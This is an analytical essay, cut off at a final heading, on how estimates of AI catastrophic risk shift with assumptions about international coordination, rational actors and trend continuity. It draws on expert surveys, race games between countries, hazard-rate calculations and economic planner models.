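# Coordination, Rationality and Trend Assumptions in Estimates of AI Catastrophic Risk

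## How catastrophic-risk estimates are built, and what sensitivity means

An estimate of AI catastrophic risk is a probability that artificial intelligence will cause very large harm within some period. "p(doom)" is the informal name for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, note that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned values of roughly 10 to 25% in interviews.

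Other sources also count lesser harms as catastrophic. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples. A single hurricane can cause losses that large. Estimates that use different definitions are hard to compare, because a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is far less serious than a 10% chance of extinction.

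Each of these figures also depends on assumptions about how people will behave, which the forecaster may make unknowingly. These assumptions concern coordination, rationality and trend continuity. Coordination is mutual adjustment by rival developers or states that lowers a shared risk, whether by treaty, informal restraint or threat. A rational actor chooses what best serves its preferences given its beliefs, and it may still be badly informed or malevolent. Trend continuity is the assumption that a measured past rate of change will persist over the forecast period.

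### Five ways to reach a number

The simplest method is to ask people who know the field. Formal versions of this are called expert elicitation. The 272-expert survey used one of them, the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of its answers between rounds. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years under business as usual, meaning that actors carry on as now and add no new safeguards. Nobody can see what went into an overall judgement of this kind. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few people have expertise in both AI development and the area where the harm would occur. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that remembering a recent, much-publicised failure can push an expert's estimate up.

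A chain of conditional probabilities makes more of the reasoning visible. The analyst splits the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. Assumptions about society's response, such as whether anyone corrects a failure in time, then belong to particular steps. Carlsmith (2021) built a much-discussed chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He also worried that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the final estimate. Four steps at 90% each give 66%, while eight give 43%.

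A third approach is to model a game. The analyst specifies who the rivals are, what each can do and how much each values every outcome, then works out what they would choose. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In such a model, the analyst assumes that the rivals are rational and derives how much they race.

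Economic growth models cover longer periods. In these models, technology raises consumption and also changes the danger, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this approach. Having a single planner with no rivals amounts to assuming perfect coordination. Growiec and Prettner instead ask how high a probability of doom a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. Their answer is the highest risk the planner would tolerate and should not be quoted as a forecast.

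Finally, trend extrapolation projects a measured growth rate forward. It usually yields a date or a level of capability, which must then be converted into a risk by another method. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause agreement between two countries and assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months, so it grows sixteenfold in two years. If it doubled every twelve months, it would grow fourfold over the same period.

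Published estimates mix these methods, so a figure calculated from equations can depend on someone's guess. Gan's paper, for example, contains a game, a trend and a 75% probability of catastrophe under unrestrained development. The 75% comes from a judgement in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### How an assumption enters the headline figure

Let X be the catastrophe and C the event that rivals coordinate. The total risk is then

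P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(not C) × P(X | not C)

where the upright bar means "given". P(X | C) and P(X | not C) are conditional estimates: each holds only in the circumstances it names. Suppose that coordination has a 20% chance, that the risk is 5% with it and 30% without it. The two branches contribute 1 and 24 percentage points, for a total of 25%. Raise the chance of coordination to 50% and they contribute 2.5 and 15, for a total of 17.5%.

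Each ten-point increase in the probability of coordination lowers the total risk by 2.5 points, because the two conditional estimates are 25 points apart. If the risk with coordination were 25% instead of 5%, the same increase in the probability of coordination, from 20% to 50%, would lower the total risk only from 29% to 27.5%.

A headline figure alone does not show any of this. Suppose a second forecaster puts the chance of coordination at 50%, with a 5% risk if it happens and a 45% risk if it does not. Her total is also 25%. If coordination became impossible, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 30% and hers would rise to 45%.

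The difference in risk between the branches may not equal the effect of a treaty. P(X | C) is the risk in worlds where rivals coordinate, and those worlds may also differ in other ways. For example, governments might have signed because the danger was easy to see and fairly easy to fix, or only after a near-disaster. Estimating what a treaty would achieve requires holding such factors fixed, which a plain conditional estimate does not do.

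### Risk that builds up over time

A probability also needs a period. Models that run through time work with a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month. Over a year, H is 0.12 and P is about 11%, slightly less than H because the catastrophe can happen only once. Over ten years, H is 1.2 and P is 70%. A constant hazard, however small, eventually makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that long-run survival is possible only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough for its sum to stay finite. If the 1% monthly rate halved every year, H would never exceed 0.24 and the risk over all future time would be 21%. Over long horizons, an assumption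 about whether the hazard declines can therefore affect the estimate more than today's level does.

The source of the hazard matters just as much. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, distinguishes state risk from transition risk, which Gan calls step risk. State risk accrues for every month that a dangerous level of capability is in use, since the system has repeated chances to be misused or to act against its developers' intentions. Transition risk accrues for every unit of capability gained, since training a stronger model is dangerous in itself. Slower development spreads the same gains over more months, which adds state risk but leaves transition risk unchanged.

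With the inputs from *Agreements Have a Clock*, whether a slowdown helps depends on what people do with the extra time. At full speed, development takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard (H) of 1.39, with state and transition risk contributing about 0.69 each. If development runs at half speed and developers learn nothing useful in the extra time, state risk doubles, which raises H to 2.08 and the probability to 87.5%. If the extra time instead allows safety research that halves the hazard at every capability level, H falls to 1.04 and the probability to about 65%. Gan does not report these last two probabilities; they are calculated from Gan's inputs.

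### Two games between rivals

If two rivals decide the speed, the standard tool is an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no actor can gain by changing only its own. Analysts usually also assume common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each side is rational, knows that the other is, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

In Gan's game, two countries each choose either to race by developing at full speed or to pause capability work while continuing safety research. A pause is the strictest form of pacing, which means holding capability to the level that safety work can support. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they split equally unless one races alone and gets all of it. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts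 0.2. When both pause, each gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and a country that races alone gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| A races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A gets more by racing whether B holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6), and B faces the same choice. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race, which carries a 40% risk and gives each 1.0, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get from mutual restraint.

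Gan keeps to that ordering of payoffs throughout. But put a different number into the same formulas and the game changes character. Say that a country racing alone runs a 40% chance of catastrophe, the same as when both race, because one reckless project is enough to ruin everybody:

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| A races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

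Now A prefers to pause if B pauses, and to race if B races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. It has two equilibria in which each side makes a definite choice, one with a 10% risk and one with a 40% risk. Which one the countries reach depends on what each expects the other to do, as well as on the payoffs. With these numbers, a country does better by pausing only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to pause too.

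The game switches from one type to the other when the danger of racing alone passes 34%. Above that threshold, the greater danger makes the safer outcome attainable, provided that both governments see the danger and trust each other to see it.

### Four kinds of sensitivity

Sensitivity is how much an estimate changes when an assumption changes. The mildest form is a gradual slope, as in the two-branch formula, where risk falls by 2.5 points for every ten-point increase in coordination.

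Game-theoretic models produce thresholds, points at which a small change in an assumption changes the outcome. In the tables above, both countries still race when the danger of racing alone rises from 20% to 33%, but mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium if it rises a little further. Gan finds another threshold in a model that includes monitoring. Two countries can sustain a pause through month 18.9, after which growing computing capacity leaves too little time to answer a secret breakout. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues identify a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. In their model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but the effect on doom risk changes sign at that market size. Extrapolating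 a slope from one side of a threshold to the other will therefore give the wrong answer, possibly with the wrong sign.

Often nobody knows the inputs well enough to choose a single value for each, so it is more useful to report the range of results across all plausible values. If the chance of coordination is between 5% and 50%, the risk with coordination is between 2% and 10%, and the risk without it is between 15% and 50%, then the total risk is between 8.5% and 48%. This range overstates the spread if the extreme values are unlikely to occur together. That is one reason the 2025 review of risk modelling describes more elaborate methods, which produce a family of risk curves with a degree of confidence in each.

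Widely different risk estimates can still lead to similar advice. In Gan's paper on safety research, moving computing capacity from customers to safety work, most of it early, cuts a starting risk of 75% to 51% and a starting risk of 25% to 14%. The condition that determines whether customers or capability research should give up the capacity is the same in both cases.

The largest changes in an estimate tend to come from changing the model's structure while keeping all its numbers the same. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a two-year mutual pause leaves a 7% risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish development ends the danger for both, for example through a defensive intervention. The risk is 79% if the other country's development must also run its course. Gan describes the first rule as an assumption, not a result.

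Growth models are also sensitive to their structural assumptions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model without any policy response, faster technological progress never increases cumulative state risk, because it shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. With transition risk, the effect of speed depends on how strongly the hazard responds to it. Total risk stays the same if doubling the pace doubles the monthly hazard, rises if the hazard more than doubles, and falls if it less than doubles. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* points to another structural assumption, made in much of the literature, that halting progress would be perfectly safe. Where risky technology already exists, however, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero.

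Uncertainty about which model is right is called structural uncertainty, and it too can be expressed in a two-branch formula. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) write the probability of an event X as P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A), where A means that the argument is sound. Their example is a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and the chance of catastrophe given such a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

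Most published estimates for AI are far higher, so such small doubts would barely change them, but larger doubts still do. If an argument gives a risk of 5%, but has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the risk is 20% if it is wrong, the overall estimate is 9.5%. The same calculation lowers very high estimates.

Showing that an estimate is sensitive to an assumption does not show that the assumption is false. The fall from 25% to 17.5% is arithmetic, and it would follow whatever governments were actually doing. Whether coordination has a 20% or a 50% chance has to be judged, so far as possible, from evidence such as the record of past agreements. Models often have little evidence for their inputs. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values that the game gives to survival and control, and Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates for the four component probabilities from which they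 build p(doom). An assumption can also be plainly wrong and hardly affect the estimate. If the risk were 29% with coordination and 30% without it, a forecaster could be completely mistaken about the chance of coordination and still be off by no more than one point.

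## What response from society expert estimates already include

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years at one in six. AI that does not share human values was the largest contributor, at one in ten. These figures are his best guesses at what will happen, so he had already allowed for people making a serious effort as the dangers grow. He writes that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compares humanity's earlier course to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects humanity to remove one before the trigger is pulled. In a six-chamber gun, that lowers the risk from one in three to one in six. He thinks there might even be time to remove the second bullet.

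Ord therefore expects society's response to halve the total risk. He does not split the one in three by cause, so he gives no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If the response halved every risk, that figure would be one in five.

He also leaves open how the halving comes about. The risk would be one in six if humanity were certain to cut it in half, or if humanity had an even chance of removing it completely or doing nothing. In the first case, the estimate already counts the whole response, so there is nothing to gain by making the response more certain. In the second, making the response certain would lower the risk from one in six to zero.

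Figures like Ord's one in six are easy to misuse. A government might decide that a one in six risk is tolerable and do nothing, although the estimate is that low partly because Ord expected governments to act. An analyst might subtract the expected benefit of a treaty from the estimate and so count part of the response twice.

### Two answers from the same panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* avoids some of this confusion by asking each expert for two sets of probabilities. Its 272 panellists came from 37 countries and answered from September to November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so each of the 24 risks was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level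 was by 2030. They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations".

The catastrophic level has thresholds for ten kinds of harm, including a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, the collapse of infrastructure across a continent, the global collapse of democracy and a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest level that any of the ten reached, according to notes it published with the data. Two experts who both answered 20% may therefore have had quite different disasters in mind. The researchers accept that the ten thresholds may not be equally severe, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

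These outcomes are all far less severe than extinction. The researchers point to forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths and produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's highest figure is 21.5%. The difference in thresholds must explain some of that gap, but the choice of forecasters may also contribute, since the tournaments used practised forecasters and the panel consisted of specialists in AI risk.

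For seven of the risks, both probabilities of catastrophic harm are available:

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 47% |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 12% | 29% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
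| False information | 12.8% | 7% | 45% |

The relative reductions are calculated from rounded figures and could be off by a few points. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) are less reliable than the rest because they come from PPC Land, a trade news site whose article misreports the panel's top concern. Inequality and unemployment, at 11%, is the fifth risk that stays above 10% with mitigations.

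"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could do mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to attack. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit both. "Competitive dynamics" is the danger that rivals racing each other release unsafe systems. The survey therefore lists coordination failure as one of 24 hazards, although it could make several of the others worse.

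The researchers offer three explanations for why the largest risks fell by the most percentage points. Experts may think those risks are easier to reduce, may believe that work on them has already begun, or may simply have had more room to lower a high number. In relative terms, five of the seven reductions lie between 39% and 47%, which looks more like a general discount of a bit over two-fifths than a separate judgement about each risk. Only competitive dynamics and environmental harm fall well outside that range, and environmental harm had the fewest experts of any risk, 34.

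### What the panel took "mitigation" to mean

The researchers described the scenario only as one in which organisations and governments make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI. They deliberately kept the description short because they worried that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on a number whose practical meaning even experts would not know. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have imagined different policies.

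In written comments, some experts described the responses they had assumed. One expert on toxic content listed stronger default filters, better moderation, labels on synthetic media, pressure from advertisers and enforcement against harassment. Another, writing about discrimination, listed bias audits, more diverse training data, human oversight and basic regulatory compliance. A company or a national regulator could do all of these without a foreign rival's cooperation.

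The scenario does not mention a treaty, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% does not measure what an international agreement would achieve, though some experts may have imagined one when they cut the risk from competitive dynamics by more than half. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists international coordination among the study's implications, on the grounds that one country's rules may leave the world exposed if others have none. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), co-author Peter Slattery says that laws and treaties may become necessary. These are the researchers' arguments, and the panel did not estimate how well such measures would work.

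The business-as-usual scenario is also vague. When the first round opened, the European Union's AI Act was already law, but its duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply. (According to PPC Land, European legislators agreed the following May to delay them until 2027.) Each expert had to decide whether enforcing a law that had already passed counted as existing practice or as a new mitigation. The scenario also assumed that practice would stay as it was in autumn 2025, before the calls in 2026 for slower development.

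### How much weight the panel's numbers can bear

The drop from 18 risks above 10% to five makes the underlying changes look larger than they were. Several risks needed only a modest cut to fall below 10%, including false information, which started at 12.8%. The researchers chose 10% as a reference level and warn that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it.

The percentages are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, and the panel disagreed most about the tails. A typical panellist may well have put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities below the average of 21.5%, which itself has a 95% interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. Asking people to spread 100 points over five boxes may also raise the catastrophic figure, because people need some confidence to leave a box empty. That could help explain why the panel gave all 24 risks, including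 exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. One expert on toxic content wrote that catastrophe from that cause alone was unlikely within five years, but still gave it a small probability.

The same experts answered for both scenarios, which strengthens the comparison because differences in temperament, expertise and reading of the severity scale should largely cancel out. The fall in estimates under sensible mitigations was statistically significant for every risk. But an expert who has just given a figure for no new mitigations could easily give a lower one for sensible mitigations without a theory of how those mitigations would work.

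Adding the 24 probabilities together would be wrong. The researchers stress in the MIT Sloan release that the risks are not independent, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few disasters account for most of the answers, the chance could be little more than the highest single figure, about 21%. The panel did not estimate the combined probability.

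The Delphi panel also did not estimate how likely each scenario was, so neither column of the table is a forecast, and that judgement is left to readers. For dangerous capabilities, the expected risk is 19.6% if the pragmatic mitigations scenario has a 20% chance, and 13.9% if it has an 80% chance. Ord included a judgement of this kind in his figures.

### Conditions specific enough to check

The Forecasting Research Institute was more exact in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist estimated 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems could match a leading team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if companies also put safeguards on their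 models and the law required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

According to these answers, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the yearly risk, and the safeguards remove 1.1 points, more than nine-tenths of the increase. The Delphi panel expected pragmatic mitigations to remove less than half of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks. The two groups' answers can be consistent because experts in the biological study judged specific measures against one danger and assumed they were in place, while the Delphi panelists also had to guess how far "pragmatic" efforts would go against everything from malware to autonomous weapons.

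Another advantage of specific conditions is that people can check whether they hold. Most of the specialists expected AI to reach the virology threshold only after 2030. In a test run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it in 2025. After that, anyone who accepted the test and the specialists' judgement had reason to use the 1.5% figure, or the 0.4% figure if both safeguards were in place. No comparable test could show whether the world had entered a state of "pragmatic mitigations".

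The answers are still opinions, because nobody has observed how often epidemics follow from AI assistance. The 1.1-point benefit also depends on the specialists being right about how attackers would try to get around the safeguards.

### What one added clause can and cannot explain

Other surveys ask about risk without mentioning society's response. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the results as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). One question asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The question included no deadline and no assumption about whether governments would intervene. A respondent could therefore answer 5% either because they expected strict regulation to contain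 a serious danger or because they expected no regulation but thought the danger was small.

Wording can change estimates even among similar respondents. Another group in the same survey estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. That is only one way AI could cause it, so the probability should be no higher than for the broader question, but the median was 10%, twice as high. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine.

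Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, adapted the general question for a lecture audience at Harvard and told respondents to assume that companies developing AI proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%. At first glance, comparing these answers with the AI researchers' figures suggests that the researchers expected governments to step in.

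The clause probably pushed answers up, but the comparison cannot show by how much, for reasons Kestin and Soares list themselves. The event was a talk by Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. People who attend such a talk are likely to be more worried than most, and only 89 of about 180 attendees completed the surveys both before and after it. The audience also chose from seven ranges, whereas the researchers had typed in a number. Finally, the audience answered more than two years after the researchers, following large advances in AI.

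A rough calculation suggests that the clause cannot explain the whole gap. Suppose the AI researchers shared the Harvard audience's 50.5% estimate of the risk without intervention, and arrived at 16.2% only because they expected intervention. Even if intervention removed all of the danger, they would have to think intervention was about 68% likely. If it removed half of the danger, even certain intervention would leave the risk at about 25%, still above their estimate. Differences between the two groups almost certainly account for a good part of the gap.

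A simple way to separate the two would have been to show a random half of the audience the question without the clause. The difference between the halves' answers would have measured the clause's effect on that audience. The 129 people who answered before the talk would have been enough to detect a large effect, but not a small one.

"Unimpeded" also differs from business as usual. The Harvard question rules out most outside intervention but allows companies to adopt new restraints of their own, which business as usual excludes. A respondent who trusted companies to do so could still give a low figure. The Harvard question also has no deadline, while the Delphi study covers only the period to 2030.

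### Numbers given in passing

The most widely circulated estimates tend to come from interviews, where the speaker is not given a scenario to assume. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December of that year that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity within thirty years. He specified an outcome and a period. In the same interview he said that only government regulation could make large companies do more research on safety, but he did not say whether his range assumed such regulation. If it did, he thinks an unregulated race is more dangerous than his range indicates, and if it did not, regulation could bring the risk below that range. The heads of AI companies have given values of 10% to 25%, but they run some of the companies whose behaviour they have to predict.

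An estimate may be ambiguous even when it states what response from society it assumes. If a researcher says there is a 50% chance that things would be fine without any coordination, "fine" could mean that humanity survives or that it goes on to flourish. "Without any coordination" could refer to the years before the first AGI or to the whole of the future. The danger could be misaligned AI alone, or it could also include new weapons that AI helps people build. Two people could therefore both say 50% while making very different predictions.

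Published estimates may also be an unrepresentative sample of what experts believe. An organisation that wants a broad audience might hesitate to print that catastrophe is as likely as not, for fear of sounding unhinged. A campaigner might leave out a colleague's estimate of 1%. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so an average of published estimates has no clear meaning, even if all the forecasters assumed the same response from society.

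### When a forecast changes the response

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of AI risk can change the outcome it predicts, because people may act on it. The forecaster then has to predict the effect of her own forecast.

Take the earlier example in which the risk is 5% if rivals coordinate and 30% if they do not. Now suppose that alarm makes coordination more likely, so that its probability is always twice the published estimate. A forecaster who publishes 30% raises the chance of coordination to 60%, and the true risk becomes 15%. One who publishes 10% gives coordination only a 20% chance, and the true risk is 25%. In general, if p is the published estimate, the risk that results is

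0.30 − 0.25 × 2p

and the two are equal only when p is 20%. That is the one figure that is still correct after everybody has acted on it. The forecaster who said 30% was not wrong about the danger of failing to coordinate. She published a conditional estimate without its condition, and if her warning works, it will look like an exaggeration.

An alarming forecast can also make coordination less likely, because a government may take it as proof that AI is powerful enough to be worth getting first. Suppose that the chance of coordination is 50% minus the published estimate. For the same technology, publishing an estimate of 10% then leaves a risk of 20%, while publishing 30% leaves a risk of 25%.

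There is little direct evidence about which reaction is more common. In the Harvard audience, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% during an event of about an hour. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. Newcomers to the subject moved the most, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it. But Kestin and Soares measured opinions at the end of the evening, when some people may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. They also did not follow up to see whether anyone acted differently.

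Some people respond to the risk by working to reduce it, while others avoid thinking about it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman announced, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal in 2026, that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, partly because he feared that AI could kill everyone. Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he resisted studying the question for some time, because he worried about what he would owe his young grandson if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years.

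According to Gowers, Tsimerman readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than mathematicians could. He argues that the mathematical work is still worth doing because cutting the probability of extinction by even 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That argument depends on how much the work lowers the risk, not on whether the risk starts at 5% or 50%.

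## A single planner and an uncontrolled race

A formal model has to specify who makes the decisions, whereas a survey respondent can leave society's response unstated. At one extreme, a single planner who cares about everybody makes every decision, which amounts to perfect coordination. At the other, rivals decide separately and cannot make binding promises. A planner model estimates how much risk ought to be accepted, while a race model estimates how much rivals would end up taking.

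### How much risk a planner would accept

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with a simple model in which a planner chooses only T, the number of years to use advanced AI. Each year of use raises consumption per person by g = 10% and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT).

The cost of one more year is δ times the value of the lives at stake. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, since economists typically value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000. The planner keeps using AI as long as

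δ × v < g

and stops when v reaches g/δ. If δ is 1%, that means stopping when v reaches 10.

As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar matters less to them while life is still worth having. How fast v rises depends on their risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is a constant plus the logarithm of consumption, so it has no upper limit. Consumption must then grow 55-fold to raise v from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, during which the risk of extinction is 33%.

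When γ is 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1, so utility never exceeds 7 however rich people become. The value of v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of 4%.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so the planner never starts. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

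Halving the yearly danger has a less obvious effect. With logarithmic utility, the cumulative hazard that the planner accepts works out at 1 − 6δ/g. A lower δ therefore raises the total risk, because the planner uses the technology for much longer. At 0.5% a year the accepted risk is 50%, and as δ approaches zero it approaches 63%. When γ is 2, it never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the yearly danger. (Jones does not report these last figures, but they follow from his formulas.)

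### What unlimited wealth is worth

In Jones's second model, all of the risk comes at the moment society adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still adopt AI.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
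| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%. People today have a utility of 6 out of a possible 7, so unlimited wealth can raise it by at most 1. A planner who expected no growth without AI would accept a one-in-seven risk for that gain. Ordinary growth would provide part of the gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk.

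Longer lives are not subject to the same limit. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which makes the future worth a third more at Jones's discount rate. That gain alone justifies a 25% risk, even without any extra consumption.

Giving more weight to future people can therefore raise or lower the acceptable risk. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI doesn't change the death rate, because the planner places more value on the future that a catastrophe would destroy. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

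The planner in these models treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, as Jones acknowledges, and they would accept less risk. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI while safety research reduces the danger.

### A planner who can pay for safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can spend money to reduce the hazard. Growiec and Prettner summarise the hazard function in *The Economics of p(doom)* as

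m = k × C^ε × x^β

where m is the hazard rate, k is a constant, C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. The planner withholds the rest to reduce risk. If ε is 1 and β is 2, doubling consumption doubles the hazard unless the consumed share falls by about 29%. If that share halves instead, the hazard halves too, but output has to quadruple to pay for it.

A planner with bounded utility will eventually make that trade. As people get richer, extra consumption adds very little to their utility and survival becomes more valuable, so the planner spends a growing share of output on safety. The hazard can rise at first and later fall. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if x falls towards zero fast enough.

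This result no longer holds if nobody withholds the output. Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and grows with consumption at 2% a year. The cumulative risk is then 27% over one century and 93% over two. If safety spending instead makes the hazard fall by 2% a year from the same starting point, the cumulative risk over all future time is about 5%. The starting figures are invented, but they illustrate how much the model depends on the planner. Growiec and Prettner note that a lack of coordination could stop society from spending enough on safety.

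### Why two planners disagree

Growiec and Prettner model a planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth after AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI is misaligned, humanity dies out immediately. In their baseline, growth after the takeover is 30% a year, the discount rate is 3% and risk aversion is 1.5, and the planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 0.28%.

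As in Jones's model, risk aversion affects the acceptable risk more than growth does. Raising the growth rate from 5% to 40% lifts the acceptable risk only from 0.11% to 0.30%, while lowering risk aversion from 1.5 to 1 lifts it from 0.28% to 45%. With risk aversion at 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. The baseline planner would accept even certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

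The two papers still differ widely when risk aversion is the same. With risk aversion of 2, Jones's planner accepts a 4.9% risk in exchange for 10% growth, while Growiec and Prettner's accepts a risk of about 0.001% in exchange for 30% growth. Most of this gap comes from the value of a year of life today in each model. Growiec and Prettner's published results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, the level at which they set utility to zero. The number looks like annual consumption in dollars, which would put subsistence at one dollar a year. In their baseline, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model.

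The last column below keeps Growiec and Prettner's formulas, growth rates and discount rate, and changes only the value of a year of life to 6.

| Risk aversion | Acceptable risk as published | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

With bounded utility, the planner still becomes more cautious, but it no longer follows that almost no risk is acceptable. A reader who thinks one year of life is worth less than 430 years of consumption has reason not to rely on the 0.28% figure.

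### A tolerable risk is not a forecast

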